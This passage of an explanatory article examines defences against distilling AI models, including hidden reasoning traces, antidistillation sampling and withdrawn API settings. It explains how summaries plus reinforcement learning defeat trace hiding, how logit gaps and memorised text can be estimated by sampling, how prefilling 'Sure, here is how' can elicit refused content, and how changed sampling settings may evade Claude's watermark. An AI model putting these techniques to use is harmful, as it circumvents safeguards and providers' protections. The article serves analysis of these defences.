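Most of these experiments measured the student right after it finished imitating the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious rival would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and is trained to favor the approaches that reached correct answers. In their tests, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave better results than either method alone. Distillation increased the range of problems a student could solve when given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to solve them on a single attempt.

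They tested how this extra training affects the protection that summaries provide. A small, unspecialised model expanded summaries and answers into approximate traces, and they trained a student model on the results. After reinforcement learning, this student had improved about as much as one trained on full traces. The researchers also applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model, and concluded that the summaries those services return are a weak defence. They informed all three providers, which approved publication.

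This works even if the reconstructed traces differ from the hidden ones, because they only have to give the student a starting point from which it can find correct solutions. Reinforcement learning then corrects many of the errors. The student still needs questions whose answers a program can check, so the result applies most directly to mathematics and code.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could instead publish the trace but alter it to make it poor training data. Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling for this purpose. The method resembles deliberately distorting classifier scores, but it changes which tokens the model writes.

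As in prediction poisoning, the provider uses a model of its own as a stand-in for the copier's. For each possible next token, it wants to know whether training the stand-in on that token would make it worse at a chosen task, such as solving mathematics problems. Testing every token separately would be far too slow. The provider therefore calculates once which small change to the stand-in's parameters would increase its errors the fastest, and makes a second copy with that change. It then compares the two copies' probabilities for each token t:

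Δ(t) = [log p_worse(t) − log p_original(t)] / ε

where ε is the size of the change. A token that the worse copy finds more likely gets a positive Δ, because training on it would push a student towards the worse copy. The teacher then samples each token with a probability proportional to

exp[log p_teacher(t) / T + λ Δ(t)]

where λ sets the strength of the defence. In the four-token example at T = 1, if λΔ is −0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and zero for the others, A's probability falls from 0.681 to 0.416 and B's rises from 0.251 to 0.508. C and D remain unlikely, so the model usually still writes a plausible token.

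Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student and a stand-in with about 3 billion each. The teacher could still answer 70 per cent of problems correctly while writing traces that made the student perform worse than it had before training on them. When they instead raised the temperature until the traces harmed the student equally, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

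Accuracy doesn't measure whether the text is readable, though. At a setting where the teacher scored 82.0 per cent, its solution to the wallet problem was mostly clear, apart from a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". At 70.8 per cent, a trace about a painter's sales began with unrelated words and a refusal to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem. At 28.4 per cent, another trace was largely nonsense, although the answer was correct.

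Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, also found correct answers after incoherent reasoning or reasoning that switched languages. They add that the method is slow because the service has to run the stand-in for every token it writes. Their alternative trains a small addition to the teacher in advance, so the service can answer customers without running the stand-in. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy on two tests of general knowledge, while its own method of rewriting traces raised it.

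The protection may also disappear with further training. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its normal level. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting caused lasting harm, but it also made most of the teacher's answers wrong. The researchers thought that even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

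### Who bears the cost of withholding

Customers pay for reasoning they cannot read. OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens GPT-5.4 mini used and bills them as output tokens, at $4.50 per million. A hidden trace of 2,500 tokens costs about 1.1 cents, and the customer cannot check the count against the text or see whether the reasoning was useful. When an answer is wrong, a developer who has only a summary may be unable to find the faulty step.

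When a model's reasoning is withheld, researchers lose evidence about how models work. Kopiczko and colleagues used an open teacher, so they could compare its reasoning with that of their students. Students trained on full traces adopted the teacher's phrasing, and 85 per cent of their early reasoning sections opened with "The user", as the teacher's usually did. Students trained on actions alone kept their own phrasing. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a closed model, and copying from visible actions may leave fewer signs of where a student's behaviour came from.

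Zhang and colleagues conclude that obscured reasoning "reduces transparency for users yet does not prevent capability stealing". Their results support a weaker claim, because withholding traces does stop the simplest kind of copying. Without an extra reconstruction step, student models trained on answers and summaries improved little at mathematics or got worse.

Besides lost revenue, Anthropic's case for making copying harder is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and that copying undermines American export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic also says it found in its own research that distilling a frontier model's general reasoning could help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If this argument is right, delaying copying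 is worthwhile even if the provider cannot prevent it, but the benefit depends on how long the delay lasts.

A provider could also remove useful detail from its final answers, but that would harm the customers it wants to serve. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may need for a paper and a rival may want as training data. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to both.

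Since the same text is useful to both, Anthropic also tries to control who receives it. It looks for coordinated activity across accounts, bans those it links to copying, and can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse. In February it reported that one reselling network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

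## Settings withdrawn from current model interfaces

Anthropic has also restricted what any customer's request may contain, whether or not it suspects copying. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, new Opus models reject prefill, in which the caller writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues it. Starting with Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, they also reject non-default values for temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenAI's reasoning models reject several of the same settings.

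The table compares what the two companies accept. The second column gives the ranges in OpenAI's API reference, which covers all its chat models together.

| | OpenAI reference | OpenAI reasoning models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of information | October 2026 | March 2026 (users' table) | October 2025 | February 2026 | August to November 2026 |
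| Temperature | 0 to 2 | usually refused | yes, but not with top-p | yes | default only |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | usually refused | yes, but not with temperature | yes | default only |
| Top-k | none listed | none listed | yes | yes | default only |
| Logit bias | −100 to 100 | depends on the model | no | no | no |
| Prefill | none listed | none listed | yes | no | no |
| Log probabilities | up to 20 per position | depends on the model | none listed | none listed | none listed |

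OpenAI has no prefill setting, but it lets callers supply text they expect to get back, such as a file with only small changes. This speeds up the reply wherever the model's own tokens match that text, without forcing the model to follow it. Google's customers have reported similar gaps in Gemini's support for logit bias and log probabilities.

### Reasoning effort and sampling at OpenAI

OpenAI warns that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, and refers developers to a separate guide for details. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that they could find no official table of which models accept which settings, and another user supplied a table.

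Whether a model accepts a setting often depends on its reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's reference lists seven levels of effort, from "none" to "max", but each model accepts only some of them. According to the users' table, GPT-5 accepts four levels from "minimal" to "high", GPT-5.1 replaces "minimal" with "none", and GPT-5.2 adds "xhigh" above "high". GPT-5 Pro accepts only "high".

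Reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", the default. A developer who raises the effort loses both settings. The table doesn't cover logit bias or log probabilities. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, return no log probabilities, so a developer has to check each model for these features.

### Anthropic's changes in order

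Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Forced tool use requires the model to call a tool, such as a search function, instead of replying in text.

| Date | Model or software | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Accepts temperature or top-p, but not both |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Rejects prefill |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Rejects non-default temperature, top-p and top-k |
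| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | Callers cannot turn reasoning off |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Rejects non-default temperature, top-p and top-k |
| 20 August 2026 | Python library 1.0 | Drops the three sampling settings |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Rejects forced tool use |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Rejects forced tool use; callers cannot turn reasoning off |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | Can reject sampling settings and prefill |

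The first step, rejecting requests that set both temperature and top-p, affected few programs. In Anthropic's example, a request with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 worked on Sonnet 3.7 but caused an error on Sonnet 4.5 until the developer removed one setting. OpenAI still accepts both but recommends changing only one.

Anthropic removed prefill in Opus 4.6. Its *Migration guide* lists the removal among the changes for Opus 4.7, but labels it as carried over from Opus 4.6. The release notes for 5 February 2026 also state that Opus 4.6 does not support prefill.

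According to the guide, the API and its client libraries changed at different times. Most of Anthropic's client libraries still define temperature, top-p and top-k, so a program that uses them can pass its automatic checks and fail only when the API rejects the request. Version 1.0 of the Python library no longer defines these settings, so a program that uses them fails before it sends a request, even if it calls an older model that still accepts them.

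By September, the list of rejected settings had grown. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* names five that return an error: a fixed budget of reasoning tokens, the sampling settings, prefill, forced tool use, and the option to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends using the effort setting to control reasoning depth, speed and cost.

### Stated and inferred reasons

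Anthropic gives no reason in its migration guide for removing the sampling settings or prefill. It recommends guiding the model through the prompt and points out that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, which makes the loss seem smaller.

In an earlier change to sampling, in May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, saying this would improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. This suggests that it had found that sampling settings could make answers worse. It also began to allow top-p values between 0.95 and 1 when reasoning was on. In the four-token example, a caller limited to that range could remove D but not C, because A and B have a combined probability of only 0.932.

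However, poorer reasoning cannot fully explain the later removal. Opus 4.7 runs without reasoning unless the caller asks for it, yet it rejects a changed temperature whether reasoning is on or off, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepts one when reasoning is off. Another possible reason is simpler support, since each setting a provider removes leaves fewer combinations to test.

Prefill, forced tool use and the option to turn reasoning off all affect how a reply begins, so they fit badly with a model that always reasons first. But this does not fully explain why prefill was withdrawn, because Opus 4.6 ran without reasoning by default.

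Preventing misuse is a plausible motive for removing prefill. A caller who begins the model's answer with an agreement, such as "Sure, here is how", may get the model to write something it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic does not give this as its reason, though it has cited misuse as a reason for other restrictions. Its *Migrating to Claude 4* says that returning a summary of the model's reasoning keeps the benefits of that reasoning "while preventing misuse".

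### The effect on measurements

Anthropic's default temperature is 1, so answers still follow the model's own probabilities, except for the very unlikely tokens that top-p removes. Without the withdrawn settings, a caller can still estimate those probabilities by counting how often each token appears in repeated samples, but this now takes much longer for rare tokens.

Suppose a caller wants to measure the gap between two tokens' logits to within about 0.1, and the true gap is 10. At temperature 1, the rarer token appears about once in 22,000 draws, and the caller needs to see it about 100 times, which takes 2.2 million draws. At temperature 2, the highest value OpenAI allows, it appears about once in 150 draws. The caller has to double the logarithm of the observed ratio to get the gap, which also doubles the error, so the caller needs about 400 appearances, or about 60,000 draws.

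A caller may be able to recover some of this speed with structured outputs, which make the answer fit a format the caller defines and which Anthropic recommends as a replacement for prefill. If the service enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it, the caller can allow only two answers and count how often each appears. To measure a logit gap of 10, the caller could compare neighbouring tokens in a series where each logit is about 1 from the next. Ten comparisons of about 5,100 draws each, or about 51,000 draws in all, would measure the full gap to within 0.1. This calculation assumes that each option is a single token, that the service applies no top-p cut, and that the model does not reason before answering.

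These measurements are harder to interpret when a model always reasons before answering. Each request may produce a different hidden reasoning trace, and the answer's probabilities depend on that trace, so the caller measures an average over many traces. In the toy model from the logit-bias attack, D's logit relative to A's was exactly 2C − B for any single context, where B and C are also measured relative to A. Suppose half the traces lead to the probabilities of prompt 1 and half to those of prompt 3. The averaged probabilities give −1.70 for B and −3.33 for C, so the formula gives −4.96 for D, but the measured value is −4.86. The pattern that revealed the hidden width therefore no longer holds exactly, even with unlimited draws.

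The removals also make it harder to extract memorised text. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage, a caller who could change k and temperature freely could get the text about once in 24 attempts. Suppose that, at the default k and temperature, the model gives each of the 47 top-ranked tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other three the probabilities of B, C and D in the four-token example. A caller who could not change these settings would then get the passage about once in 800,000 attempts.

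Without greedy decoding, a single request is no longer guaranteed to reproduce a 50-token passage in which every token ranks first. At T = 1, if each token has a probability of 0.9, extracting the passage would take about 194 attempts on average. If the model has memorised the passage well enough to give each token a probability of 0.99, about 61 per cent of attempts would succeed.

Prefill gave callers another way to test for memorised text. In Anthropic's example, the caller ended the request with the start of Claude's reply, "Hello, my name is", and Claude continued with its name. A caller could instead supply the first half of a book passage and see whether the model wrote the second half. Without prefill, the caller has to ask for the continuation in an ordinary message, and the model may refuse or add an introduction.

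### What developers lose

A temperature of 0 did not guarantee identical answers, but it made them much more consistent. In the four-token example, it would almost always select A. At T = 1, two runs choose the same token only 53 per cent of the time. A developer could run each request five times and take the majority answer, but this would cost five times as much, and A would win an outright majority only about 81 per cent of the time.

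The effort setting controls how much the model reasons, not how randomly it chooses words, so it does not replace temperature. OpenAI has also deprecated its seed setting, which asked the service to make the same random choices when a caller repeated a request. OpenAI never guaranteed that this would work.

Structured outputs can work better for developers who used prefill to get data in a fixed format, because they make the whole answer fit the format and not just its first characters. ProAndMax's *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* gives the example of a program that extracts a name and prefills the opening characters of a data record. Anthropic took structured outputs out of beta for its 4.5 models on 29 January 2026, a week before it released Opus 4.6.

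Developers had to rewrite their programs, and ProAndMax complained that there had been no deprecation period. ProAndMax wrote a wrapper that turns the prefilled text into an instruction to begin the answer with it. This avoids the error, but the model may not follow the instruction exactly. Structured outputs also don't help much when a writer wants the model to continue a half-finished paragraph.

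Some failures affected people whose coding tools wrote the requests for them. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the Cursor forum, a staff member confirmed that the code editor was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service. In June 2026, more than four months after Opus 4.6 came out, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted a prefill error message in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. The user couldn't tell whether Anthropic's model or Google's tool had changed.

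The intermediary OpenRouter avoids such errors by ignoring temperature, top-p and top-k in requests to Opus 4.7. The request succeeds, but a developer who set the temperature to 0 may not realise that the answers have become more random. Anthropic's API returns an error, which is more disruptive but makes the change obvious.

Developers can keep the old settings by staying with older models that accept a temperature in every request, but only until those models are retired. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and most remaining versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026.

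### Stream padding and watermarks

OpenAI has also added a setting that controls a protection on its output. Many programs display an answer as the model writes it, which the service sends as a stream of small messages. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the network, but not the size of each message. If the service sends each word separately, someone who knows that an insurer's reply will end in either "approved" or "denied" could tell which by checking whether the last message carried eight letters or six.

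To prevent this, OpenAI adds random characters to a separate field in each message to even out the sizes. It describes the padding as a mitigation for "certain side-channel attacks", which infer information from indirect signs such as message size. The padding is on by default and makes the stream slightly larger. A caller who trusts the network between its program and OpenAI can turn it off to save bandwidth.

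Letting the caller turn off the padding makes sense because the padding protects the caller's data from a third party. The same choice would defeat a restriction aimed at the caller, such as OpenAI's rule that log probabilities exclude logit bias. However, the caller's interests may differ from those of its customers. An insurer that turns off the padding, for example, saves bandwidth, but its policyholders bear the risk if someone is watching the network.

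Anthropic's text watermark is a hidden statistical mark that helps identify text written by Claude. Anthropic warns that text from one model, Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the watermark if the caller has changed the temperature, top-p or top-k. Text watermarks often work by slightly influencing the random choice of tokens, which would explain why these settings matter. A caller who wants to pass off the text as human writing therefore has a reason to change them.

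Opus 4.7 rejects changes to sampling settings, so callers cannot use them to avoid its watermark. This may be a useful effect of withdrawing the settings, but Anthropic has not given it as a reason. The text watermark first appears in Anthropic's release notes in September 2026, more than four months after Opus 4.7 began rejecting these changes.
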